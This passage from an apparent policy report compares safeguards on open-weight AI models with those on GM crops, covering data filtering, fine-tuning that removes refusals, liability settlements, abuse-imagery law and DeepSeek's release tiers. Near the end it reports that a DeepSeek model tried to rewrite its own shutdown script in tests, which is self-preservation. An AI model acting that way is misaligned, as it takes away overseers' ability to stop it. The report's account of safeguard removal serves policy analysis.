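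The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, reasoning that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This brought no clear benefit, and the models sometimes scored better on the dangerous topics. They may have learned enough about the style of biology questions from the false documents to guess well.

### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them less able to use the passage, but no combination of defences held up when the models were also fine-tuned. The researchers point out that a person who can look up a dangerous fact doesn't need the model to repeat it. This is less reassuring when a model can search for many documents, connect them and plan the work,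 as AI agents increasingly can.

Filtering also seems to remove knowledge but not tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusals, because a model that doesn't know how to handle a pathogen might still be willing to write a threatening letter.

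Computer hacking may be the hardest case for filtering. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because knowing how to attack a network is closely tied to knowing how to defend it. A model stripped of everything useful to attackers would probably be a poor programming assistant. Filtering is therefore most promising for biology and least promising for cyberattacks, where leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

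Even in biology the results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering didn't work when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss, and that filtering narrower scientific topics has worked less well than filtering whole fields. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and much weaker than commercial ones. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless biology left in its training data.

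### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

An originator who can't rely on safeguards can still test what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning it for dangerous biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI let the biology version browse the web, so the test also covered facts a user could look up.

OpenAI had judged o3, the closed model that outperformed the modified gpt-oss, to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. The modified version was possibly a little better at biology than other open-weight models but did not advance much beyond them. OpenAI used these results in its case for releasing gpt-oss.

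One objection is that OpenAI chose both the threshold for high risk and the closed model for comparison, and it had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison with o3 also favors gpt-oss, because OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 and suspend their accounts, so an open-weight model with the same abilities would be more dangerous. And closed models keep improving, so a developer that always compares its open model with its best closed one can release a more dangerous model every year and still pass the test.

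Supporters can reply that testing against a baseline the developer chose is better than not testing, and that OpenAI compared its model with other open-weight models as well as its own product. Anyone could already download those other models, so a release that adds little to them gives an attacker little new. OpenAI also had outside experts review its method, and after release anyone could fine-tune the weights and check the result.

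The reply is reasonable, but checking after release comes too late to stop anything. Comparing a model only with existing open-weight models also lets each new model pass if it is slightly more dangerous than the last, and these small increases can add up to a large one. A government or an independent institute could avoid this by setting a fixed limit, such as how much a model may improve a novice's performance on a set of laboratory tasks, and running the test itself.

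No test of this kind can prove that a model is safe. O'Brien and colleagues say that the attacks in their own experiments give only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, since someone else may find a better attack. Once an open-weight model is released, attackers have unlimited time to look for one. An originator should therefore leave a wide margin below whatever limit applies.

### Would a durable safeguard block honest changes?

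The Terminator story raises the worry that a safeguard nobody can remove would also block legitimate uses. Sterile seed would have stopped honest farmers from saving seed as reliably as it stopped GM traits from spreading. Similarly, a model that resisted all fine-tuning would prevent a hospital from adapting it to medical notes as well as a criminal from adapting it to weapons. Most people who download weights do so to run or change the model without asking anyone.

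Filtering is closer to the method that Monsanto did not rule out in 1999, which would have switched off one trait and left the seed fertile. The hospital can still train a filtered model on whatever it likes. But farmers would have lost the trait they were paying for, while hardly anyone wants a model for its knowledge of biological weapons.

Some honest users need knowledge close to the dangerous material that a filter targets. A vaccine researcher may want a model that understands how viruses spread between mammals, and the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a good deal of harmless biology along with the dangerous kind. *Deep Ignorance* tested school and college biology separately and found little damage, but virologists work at a far more advanced level. The vaccine researcher could give the filtered model the relevant papers and ask about them. This works because the model can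 still use information supplied in a prompt, which is also why filtering is incomplete as a safeguard. A developer who closed that gap would also take away the researcher's best alternative.

Training against tampering is more worrying on this point. TAR made the Llama model much worse at answering general questions, which would affect everyone who used it. Hossain and colleagues measured how much general ability the defended models kept, which isn't the same as how easily someone could teach them a new and legitimate skill. A defence could do well on the general test and still make the model hard for hospitals to adapt.

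Sirisha Rambhatla, a University of Waterloo researcher who worked on TamperBench, calls open-weight models essential to AI research and accountability despite its results. Much of that research involves changing a model's weights to see how its behavior changes. A safeguard that prevented such changes would make it harder for outsiders to find the model's flaws, including flaws in the safeguard itself.

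### An experiment that would settle it

A developer could test whether a durable safeguard is possible by training two models as capable as the best current open-weight ones, identical except that one is trained without hazardous material. Independent teams with a fixed budget for computing, data and expert help would then try to give that model the other model's dangerous abilities, with search tools allowed. Other teams would adapt both models to legitimate work, such as vaccine research or hospital records.

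The safeguard would count as durable if closing the gap cost about as much as acquiring the same abilities without the model, and if the legitimate teams did about equally well with both models. If a team could close the gap for a few thousand dollars, filtering would take only somewhat longer to undo than refusal training. Originators would then have to assume that every safeguard in a model will fail when they decide whether to release it.

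Training a large model twice, with and without filtered data, would be very expensive, and nobody could responsibly publish the unfiltered version if it turned out to be dangerous. It would be cheaper to start by repeating *Deep Ignorance* with pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, to see whether the protection grows or shrinks as the models become more capable. If it shrank steadily, the largest pair would hardly be worth paying for.

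## Who has paid when seeds or models caused harm after release

If later users can remove any safeguard, some harm will happen after release, and somebody has to pay for it. American farmers have sued seed companies over three GM crops that turned up in grain whose buyers didn't want them. The companies that developed the crops agreed to pay more than $2.3 billion in the three main settlements, although other people had often mixed the grain.

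### StarLink maize

StarLink maize made an insect-killing protein called Cry9C. The EPA couldn't rule out that Cry9C causes allergies in people, so in 1998 it approved the maize only for animal feed and industrial uses such as biofuel. Aventis CropScience, which held the approval, had to keep StarLink apart from maize meant for food. Growers had to sign contracts promising to sell it only for permitted uses, and to leave 660 feet between StarLink and other maize. *The StarLink Situation* reproduces the instructions that had to come with the seed, which included reading the bag tag and a guide before using it.

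The grower agreements failed, and in 2000 StarLink turned up in food. Farmers who bought the seed received a contract and a bag tag, but the people who stored and transported the harvest had neither, and StarLink grain looks like any other maize.

Aventis paid for much of the clean-up. In January 2001 it signed an agreement with 17 states to pay eligible growers 25 cents for each contaminated bushel, including ordinary maize grown within 660 feet of StarLink, according to Natural Products Insider's *Aventis Signs Settlement with Farmers* (2001). Inspectors diverted a whole shipment if they found Cry9C in one kernel in 400. Farmers Weekly's *GM contamination compensation deal* quotes a company spokeswoman as saying that Aventis was paying for all the test kits, which ran into the millions.

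Farmers who had never planted StarLink also sued, because the scare had hurt the market for their maize. According to farmdoc daily (2011), a federal court in Illinois ruled that Aventis had a duty to keep StarLink out of the food supply, and later approved a $110 million settlement. University of Illinois' *StarLink Settlement Deadline* (2003) said farmers could expect about $1 or $2 for each acre of non-StarLink maize they had harvested as grain in 2000. Farmers whose own crops or equipment StarLink had contaminated could claim more, but the settlement capped those claims at $10 million in total (SeedQuest, *Settlement proposed in non-StarLink corn farmer class action litigations*). StarLink had earned less than $1 million, and an early estimate put the eventual bill for Aventis's parent company at up to $1 billion.

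Afterwards, Aventis vice-president John Wichtrich said the company should not have accepted approval for feed alone, and Aventis said it would in future seek only joint approval for food and feed. In effect, the company gave up on safeguards that depend on every later holder keeping a crop out of food.

### LibertyLink 601 rice

Bayer CropScience had developed LibertyLink 601, a rice that tolerates one of its herbicides, but had not put it on the market. The rice was growing only on test sites, according to World Grain, and nobody had approved it for people to eat. In August 2006 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it had found traces of LibertyLink 601 in the country's long-grain rice. Several importing countries banned American rice, and prices fell.

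The safeguard was isolating the test plots. Farmers had signed no agreement about LibertyLink 601 and had no reason to think they were growing it, so Bayer could hardly blame them. More than 11,000 farmers, exporters, mills and dealers joined the litigation. A federal judge refused to let the growers sue as a single class and instead held a series of test trials. Claims Journal's *Bayer Pays $750 Million to Settle Rice Contamination Cases* (2011) reports that the farmers won six jury verdicts. In one state trial, a jury awarded $940,000 to six Arkansas growers.

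In July 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million. According to Farm Progress, this was on top of earlier settlements with some of the plaintiffs. Bayer still denied negligence (DW, 2011).

The Department of Agriculture had lifted its controls on LibertyLink 601 by the time of the settlement (Insurance Journal, 2011). That didn't help Bayer much, because the farmers were claiming for lost sales and lower prices rather than for any danger to health. An originator can therefore owe a lot of money for a product that regulators later decide needs no special controls.

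### Viptera maize

Syngenta's Viptera maize, which carries the MIR162 trait for protection against earworms, cutworms and similar pests, was legal to grow in the United States. Syngenta began selling it before China had approved the trait. Farmers and grain handlers routinely mixed Viptera with other maize, and China rejected American maize. The missing safeguard was waiting for a large foreign buyer's approval, which Syngenta itself had decided not to do.

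The farmers argued that Syngenta knew China was a large and growing market. Syngenta answered that industry lists from 2007 and 2009 had not named China as a key importer of maize. It also blamed the weather for the fall in prices, arguing that two droughts had pushed them up and a good harvest had then brought them down. Syracuse Law Review's *Syngenta Settles U.S. Corn Litigation* sets out both sides.

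In June 2017 a jury awarded $217.7 million to more than 7,000 Kansas growers, or roughly $31,000 each. Syngenta appealed, but in September it agreed to settle during a second trial, in which Minnesota farmers were seeking $400 million. News agencies put the settlement at $1.5 billion, according to Tidgren's *Syngenta Agrees to Settle GMO Claims Brought by U.S. Farmers*. The US District Court for the District of Kansas gave preliminary approval in April 2018. Its later *Final Order and Judgment* left out four companies' separate suits, including one by the grain trader Louis Dreyfus.

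Stoll Berne's *Syngenta $1.5 Billion Settlement of GMO Corn Class Action Approved* lists four groups that could claim: growers who had bought Viptera, growers who hadn't bought Syngenta's seed, grain handlers and ethanol producers. Growers who had helped spread the trait could therefore claim as victims of Syngenta's decision to launch early. This makes the Viptera case better evidence about responsibility for a release than for what later users do.

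### A neighbour who did not have to pay

In Western Australia, organic farmer Steve Marsh sued Michael Baxter, who grew an approved GM canola on adjoining land. Baxter swathed the crop, cutting it and leaving it in rows to dry, and some of it ended up on Marsh's farm, Eagle Rest. Marsh's organic certifier, NASAA, then withdrew certification from part of the farm. In submissions to the Supreme Court of Western Australia, the Marshes argued that Baxter should have planted further away and harvested the crop without swathing it.

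The Marshes lost at trial in 2014 and again in September 2015, when the Court of Appeal ruled against them by two to one (Lederman and Mainland, 2015, *Organic farmer loses WA Court appeal against GMO crop neighbour*). The High Court refused to hear an appeal. The Marshes had suffered pure economic loss, meaning they lost money without injury or damage to property. The law firm Russell Kennedy explains that, when choosing how to harvest, Baxter did not have to consider whether a private certifier might penalise his neighbour. The nuisance claim also failed, because the court did not think Baxter had interfered unreasonably with the Marshes' use of their land.

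*Breaking New Ground?* (Bunn and Douglas, 2024) describes this as a narrow view of when people can recover pure economic loss. One of the three appeal judges dissented, and a court elsewhere might well decide differently. The case still shows how weak a claim can be against a downstream user who used a legal product in an ordinary way.

| Case | Safeguard | Who let it fail | Who paid | Afterwards |
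|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink | Keeping feed maize out of food | Growers and grain handlers, under a system Aventis had to run | Aventis: $110 million, plus other payments | Aventis said it would seek only joint food and feed approval |
| LibertyLink 601 | Isolating test plots | Bayer, which denied negligence | Bayer: up to $750 million, plus earlier settlements | US regulators lifted their controls on the rice |
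| Viptera | Waiting for China's approval | Syngenta, by selling first | Syngenta: $1.5 billion | China approved Duracade, a newer Syngenta maize in the same litigation, in 2017 |
| Marsh v Baxter | Distance and careful harvesting, neither of which the court required | Nobody, in the court's view | The Marshes bore their own loss | The High Court let the ruling stand |

### Why the seed companies had to pay

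Everyone knew which companies had developed StarLink, LibertyLink 601 and Viptera, and all three could afford to pay. A lawyer can take a case for thousands of farmers if the defendant is a large company. Suing each grower or grain elevator that had mixed two loads of maize would have cost more than most of them could pay.

A laboratory could also find the trait in the grain. Inspectors checked trucks and barges for Cry9C with a kit resembling a home pregnancy test. A positive result identified one company's product, even if nobody could trace the kernel to a particular farm. In the village in South Africa's Eastern Cape, researchers also identified the trait in saved seed without working out how it got there. Not knowing the route would have been a serious problem for anyone trying to blame a neighbour, but much less of a problem for a claim against the developer.

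The losses were also commercial. Maize and rice have market prices, so economists could argue about how much a scare had lowered them, and a court could compensate farmers by the acre or the bushel.

The farmers also had the advantage that nobody had altered the product. StarLink kernels in food still made Cry9C, as their developer had designed them to. These were cases of mixing and escape, so the developers couldn't use the defence that succeeded in the New York machine-guard case, where someone else had altered the machine. The seed cases therefore provide strong precedents for making an originator pay when a trait spreads, but hardly any for making it pay after someone deliberately changes the product.

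The precedents also have legal limits. A settlement shows only that a company preferred paying to risking a loss at trial, not that it was liable. Farmers got money mainly for harm to a market. If StarLink had caused a few allergic reactions and no fall in prices, each victim would have had to prove which meal caused the reaction, and the total payout might have been far smaller.

### Recorded harm from modified models

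The best-documented harm from modified models is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them taken down, identified 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that girls appeared in 98% of the still images where analysts had recorded age and gender. The IWF also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from about 13 in 2024.

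The counts are evidence that the problem is large and probably growing, but they include only what analysts found. Images and videos together rose by only 14% between 2024 and 2025, to about 8,000, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The figures also don't separate images made with modified open-weight models from those made with closed services or unmodified models.

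Other evidence shows modification plays a part. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train off-the-shelf models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to other offenders. The IWF found one anonymous web page with links to customised models depicting 128 named victims.

In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports to a British removal service about sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing tools rather than AI.

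The evidence on cyberattacks is weaker. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The warning is good evidence that criminals use open models but weak evidence that the attacks depended on removing safeguards, because an attacker may not need to modify a model that already does what they ask.

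### Which of the seed conditions hold for models

The originator of a well-known open-weight model is usually as easy to identify as Bayer was. Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI could also pay large claims, although a victim in Britain or America might struggle to collect from a Chinese company. Some originators are start-ups or universities, which may be unable to pay such claims.

Harm is much harder to trace to a model than to a seed. A StarLink kernel carried its engineered DNA into the food supply, but an abuse image or a stolen database doesn't contain the weights of the model that helped produce or steal it. Investigators generally have to seize the offender's computer to find those weights. An image may contain traces of the software that made it, but an offender can obscure them by editing or compressing the file.

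The losses also differ. A company that loses money in a cyberattack has a commercial claim much like the farmers', and can add up its lost sales and repair bills. An abused child's injury has no market price. Some victims may never learn that an image of them exists, and those who do may not want a public trial.

Another difference from the seed cases is that most of these victims were harmed by a criminal using the originator's model. If the criminal deliberately changed the model, the originator could also try the machine-guard defence, which was not available to the seed companies.

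It is unclear whether any court has held an originator liable for someone else's modified version of an open-weight model. No such judgment is cited as a standard reference the way the StarLink ruling is for GM crops. A likely first case would involve a business that lost money and an attacker whose model police recovered, because it would meet more of the seed conditions than the abuse cases do. The business would still need to show that the same attack would not have happened with another available model.

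### A British offence for makers and holders

British law already made it a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not prohibit the customised models that offenders used to make them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply it. The Act defines "thing" to include programs, electronic information and services, so the offence should cover a model's weights and a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

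This offence makes whoever creates, holds or passes on the specialised version criminally liable. The factsheet says that it "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse. Because possession is enough, prosecutors don't have to find out who first modified the model or prove that its holder used it. This largely avoids the tracing problem when police already have the computer.

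A person accused of possessing or supplying a model has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was for. Someone who received it without asking also has a defence to possession if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A site that stores users' files is not guilty if it didn't know about the model when the user uploaded it and removed it promptly after finding out. Directors can be guilty along with their company if they consented to or connived in the offence. The law therefore gives a repository such as Hugging Face a reason to act on complaints, but doesn't require it to inspect every upload.

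A general image model with its safety training removed would probably fall outside the offence, unless prosecutors could show that somebody had adapted it for abuse imagery. This is a large gap, because an "uncensored" model can serve many purposes, including making such imagery. The IWF wants the government to go further. In a poll it published in March 2026, 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Such a rule would move part of the burden back to originators.

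A developer who tests whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime by producing one. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a power that lets ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests. Without such permission, it would be unfair to blame a model's original developer for not testing directly for this harm, although the developer could still remove abuse images from the training data.

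The offence may not be in force yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but under its commencement section, most of it starts only when ministers choose a date. The official legislation website still listed the offence as not in force in late August. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a first group of provisions started on 29 June, including measures on tools that make fake intimate images. The Home Office published police guidance on those separate offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

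Some reports treat the abuse-model offence as already in force. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), relaying an October article in The Guardian, says Britain already bans adapting or distributing models for this purpose. Ministers may have brought the offence into force after August, or the article may refer to a law that Parliament has passed but ministers have not yet brought into force. Either way, the offence is too new for anyone to know whether it deters people. It also punishes the offender without compensating the child, so somebody else would have to pay if the offender has no money.

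### Tracing a model's ancestry

Researchers' tests that trace a model's ancestry would help in a dispute over whether a seized model came from Llama or Qwen. A victim could use them to identify the original developer, who is usually the easiest party to identify. The person who removed the safeguard may appear in the model's family tree only under an invented username, or not at all if they never published their version.

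Even an accurate lineage test can produce many false matches when investigators compare a model with millions of others. Suppose a test wrongly reports a family relationship for 1% of unrelated models. Checking a seized model against 50 likely ancestors would produce at most about half a false match on average, while checking it against all 3 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 30,000. Lineage tests are therefore much better for confirming a suspected relationship than for searching for an unknown one.

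Account records would help more. A hosting site could verify the identity of people who publish widely downloaded models and keep the details in case a court requests them. This would cover the few large repackagers behind about half of the compressed copies. It would do little about offenders who trade models privately, and honest publishers would lose some of their anonymity.

### Insurance

Insurance can help when someone carelessly modifies a seed or model and can't afford to pay for the harm. If a small company fine-tunes a model for customer service and accidentally weakens its refusals, a liability policy could compensate an injured customer. The insurer could also require a safety test before selling the policy. But liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm, and a person who strips out safeguards under a false name won't buy one.

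Originators could insure themselves against claims over modified versions. Insurers would struggle to set the price, as they have with damage from GM organisms, because there are so few past claims. The expected cost of a policy that pays $1 billion after a catastrophe is $100,000 a year if the annual chance of one is one in 10,000, but $10 million if it is one in 100. Nobody has enough data to choose confidently between those figures, so an insurer would probably charge a large margin, cap the payment or refuse to offer the policy.

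Compulsory insurance would therefore suit companies that build products on modified models much better than it would suit everyone who publishes such a model. Those companies have customers and premises, and regulators can find them. For hobbyists, the requirement would mostly work as a ban on sharing.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without first finding whoever modified the seed or model. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau similarly uses money from motor insurers to compensate people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. Insured drivers end up paying for those without insurance, which many people accept because the injured person would otherwise get nothing.

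Once the companies had paid the StarLink and Viptera settlements, farmers could fill in a form and receive a standard payment without showing whose maize had mixed with whose. Many eligible people still didn't claim. Third World Network reports that only about 8,000 of Nebraska's 25,000 maize farmers asked for StarLink money, receiving $1,235 each on average. For Viptera, 52% of the 650,000 people and businesses in the class had claimed by the time the judge approved the settlement. An equal split would have given each claimant about $4,400 before legal costs.

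The farmers had harvest records, and lawyers had advertised the money to them. A fund for victims of abuse imagery would have to find people who may not know they qualify, and set payments without a market price as a reference. A 2018 US law provides a partial precedent. It created a fund that makes fixed payments to victims of child abuse imagery with money collected from convicted offenders. A similar fund for AI-generated images would need other sources of money if the police seldom caught offenders.

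It is harder to decide who else should contribute. A fund would need $75 million a year to cover a settlement the size of LibertyLink's every decade. Spread equally across 3 million hosted models, that would be $25 per model, which Meta could easily pay but which would be unreasonable for a student who has uploaded a dozen experiments. If the ten largest originators split the cost instead, each would pay $7.5 million a year, which they could afford.

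The fund could reward careful originators by charging less for models that had passed independent testing, or it could recover money from any originator or modifier it later proved negligent. A government could collect from companies that do business in its country, but an originator with no office or customers there could publish its weights and pay nothing.

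## What safeguard duties cost those who adapt, and who takes over when the originator leaves

An originator facing insurance premiums, fund contributions and compulsory tests might decide not to release anything. Opponents of heavy duties claim that this leaves others with less to adapt, while supporters claim that light duties leave nobody to maintain safeguards. GM crops provide evidence on both claims, because they need some of the most expensive approvals in farming and the first patents on GM traits have already expired.

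### What it costs to approve a GM trait

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of bringing a biotech crop trait to market is $136 million. The consultancy Phillips McDougall calculated it in 2011 from figures supplied by six large developers, according to ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011). The total includes discovering and developing the trait, although people often cite it as the price of approval. Regulatory work accounted for about $35 million.

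A second consultancy, AgbioInvestor, repeated the survey in 2022 with four companies, which AgroPages names as BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta. AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* reports that the total cost had fallen by $21 million since the first survey, but that a trait took over three years longer to reach the market.

| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
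|---|---|---|
| Total cost per trait | $136 million | $115 million |
| Regulatory part | About $35 million | About $43 million |
| Time from discovery to market | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |

The companies supplied their own figures and had an interest in making regulation look expensive. Both surveys covered traits in major crops that were approved for planting in two countries and for import in several more, so their figures reflect the cost of selling worldwide. In *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops*, Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007) estimated a much lower regulatory cost for a new maize trait, roughly $6 million to $15 million.

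Even the lower figures are a serious obstacle for a minor crop, because approval costs about the same however few farmers plant it. Suppose a trait earns its developer $10 an acre and costs $43 million to approve. American farmers plant about 90 million acres of maize, so the developer could recover the money from less than 5% of one year's crop. Bangladesh has only about 124,000 acres of aubergine, so the developer would need about 35 years to recover the same sum, even if every grower there bought the trait.

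Economists disagree about whether approval costs also concentrated the seed industry. Public scientists in North America brought GM papaya and flax to market before 2000, but few have done so with other crops since. In 2019, crops other than maize, soybean, cotton and canola covered less than 2% of the world's GM cropland. This is consistent with only large companies selling major crops being able to afford approval.

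The timing of the seed company mergers is evidence against the explanation that approval costs drove them. The US Department of Agriculture's *Research Investments and Market Structure* (Fuglie et al., 2011) found that the four largest companies' share of the world seed market grew from 21% in 1994 to 54% in 2009. Many of the important mergers came in the 1990s, when companies were buying patents and the best varieties to put their traits into. The market for vegetable seed, which is mostly not GM, also became more concentrated. Approval costs are therefore probably a better explanation for why universities and small firms seldom launch GM crops than for why large companies bought one another.

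### A seed library in Pennsylvania

A testing duty can also stop people from sharing ordinary seed. On Earth Day 2014, the Joseph T. Simpson Library in Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania, launched a collection that let gardeners take seed and return some of their harvest. The state's Department of Agriculture told the library that it would break a 2004 law unless staff tested each packet for germination and other information, according to WHYY's *Pa. seed library plan dies on vine*. According to Shareable's *Setting the Record Straight on the Legality of Seed Libraries*, testing would have required around 400 seeds of each variety, which is more than many gardeners would have to donate. The library switched to handing out only commercially packaged seed.

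In *"Feds" shut down Mechanicsburg's Seed Library?*, the local garden writer Weigel (2014) corrected viral posts that blamed federal agents for shutting down the library. The state officials did have safety reasons. *The Affair of the Vicious Vegetable Seeds* (Cooke, 2014) lists mislabelled seed, invasive or poisonous plants and unwanted cross-pollination. But a germination test shows only whether seed sprouts, so the most burdensome part of the rule did little about these dangers.

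Several other states followed Pennsylvania, according to the Cornucopia Institute's *Protect Seed Libraries* (2014). In June 2015 a coalition of growers and lawyers wrote to Pennsylvania's agriculture secretary, arguing that officials were misapplying a law meant for people who sell seed. According to the Public Interest Law Center's *Seed Libraries in Pennsylvania Allowed to Engage in Free Seed Exchange*, the department agreed that the library was not a "distributor". It later said it encouraged such libraries. The coalition still wanted an exemption in the law, because officials could change their interpretation again. Minnesota, Nebraska and California passed laws exempting non-commercial seed sharing in 2015 and 2016.

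The damage was mostly local. Concern about the law deterred libraries in Pennsylvania, but the number of seed libraries nationwide grew from about 300 in 2014 to more than 350 by March 2016, according to Farm and Dairy's *Swapping seeds?* and WPSU's *Seed Libraries in Pennsylvania Allowed to Engage in Free Seed Exchange*.

An exemption for people who modify AI models should depend on what the model can do as well as on whether anyone pays for it. Exempting free exchange makes sense when the worst likely result is a poor tomato crop, but less sense for more dangerous material, such as the GM maize that Eastern Cape farmers gave their neighbours or the AI models that people publish with refusals removed.

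### Bt brinjal

Bangladesh has tried combining a safeguard duty with freedom to save seed. The Indian company Mahyco developed an aubergine that makes a Bt toxin against the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the plant. The public Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute (BARI) bred the trait into local varieties with American aid. Bangladesh approved four of them in October 2013, and 20 farmers planted the first crop of "Bt brinjal" a few months later. The varieties are not hybrids, so farmers can save seed that breeds true, and they owe no royalty.

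*The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of one variety with 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Farmers in a randomly chosen half of the villages grew Bt brinjal, and the others grew the same variety without the trait. The Bt growers' yields were 51% higher and their pesticide costs 37.5% lower. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the trait worked, but the trial covered one season, and participants received seedlings and advice that other farmers might not get.

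BARI tells growers to plant about 5% of the plot with a border of ordinary brinjal as a refuge. There appears to be no national survey of how many do so that is comparable to the reports American seed companies had to file. As in the Eastern Cape, the instruction may not reach farmers who get saved seed from a neighbour. Resistance is a worry because Bt brinjal relies on a single toxin, Cry1Ac, and the pink bollworm became resistant to that toxin in Indian cotton.

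Ordinary brinjal on neighbouring farms probably provides much of the refuge for now. About 27,000 farmers, a minority of the country's brinjal growers, grew the Bt varieties in 2018. The lack of widespread crop failures so far is therefore weak evidence that farmers are following the refuge instruction. As more farmers switch to Bt varieties, this unplanned refuge will shrink and the border will matter more.

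Bangladesh, India and the Philippines made different decisions about the same trait. India's regulators cleared Bt brinjal in 2009, but the environment minister imposed a moratorium in February 2010. The Philippines approved its own version of the crop in 2022, and a court revoked the permit two years later in a case that also concerned rice.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Many children in poor countries get too little of it, which can blind or kill them. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues described the first version in 2000. Its humanitarian licence lets farmers who earn less than $10,000 a year grow the rice and save the seed without paying royalties. The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and for commercial planting in 2021.

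MASIPAG, the Philippine farmers' network that supports open-source seed principles, joined Greenpeace and others in challenging the approvals of Golden Rice and Bt aubergine. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both crops' permits, citing the lack of full scientific certainty about their effects. It halted commercial planting until the government proved that the crops were safe and met all legal requirements. The dispute went to the Supreme Court, which had not restored the permits by 2025.

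Supporters of Golden Rice say that excessive caution leads to deaths. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* that delays in India alone had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. That estimate depends on the rice having been ready to plant. Stone and Glover (2017) argue in *Disembedding Grain* that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties, so opponents and regulators can't have caused the whole delay.

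Golden Rice is good evidence that heavy safeguard duties can burden most the originators who offer the most freedom to adapt. A company can pay for years of hearings out of later sales, but a public institute that gives away its seed has no such income. The opponents' best argument is that a trait is hard to recall once farmers share the seed, and that those who want to keep traditional rice free of it would bear the consequences. But food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had already found no safety concern with eating Golden Rice, and no new crop, GM or conventional, is likely to meet a standard of full certainty.

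### What duties have done to model releases

Legal risk has already changed where some developers offer their models. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. These restrictions clearly limit the freedom to adapt, but they are weak evidence about safety duties because Meta's complaint was largely about privacy law and training data.

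Safety testing has delayed releases, though not for very long. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released gpt-oss the following month. Thinking Machines Lab tested its Inkling models for dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful content in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst abilities. It published the weights after concluding that they were unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. Both companies tested voluntarily, and a legal duty could take longer and cost more to meet.

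DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of some of the most widely used open-weight models, announced a stricter policy on 3 December 2026, under which it will rate each unreleased model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table summarises the tiers as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes them.

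| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models offered through controlled channels | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above those leading models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's limits |

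DeepSeek will approve its online service and downloadable weights separately, and will test the weights without the filters that protect its own service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by the research group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

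The policy might keep DeepSeek's most capable models off users' own computers, leaving people to adapt older or less risky ones. But it is too new to have measurably affected releases, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first two tiers also have the same weakness as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss: they depend on what other developers have already published.

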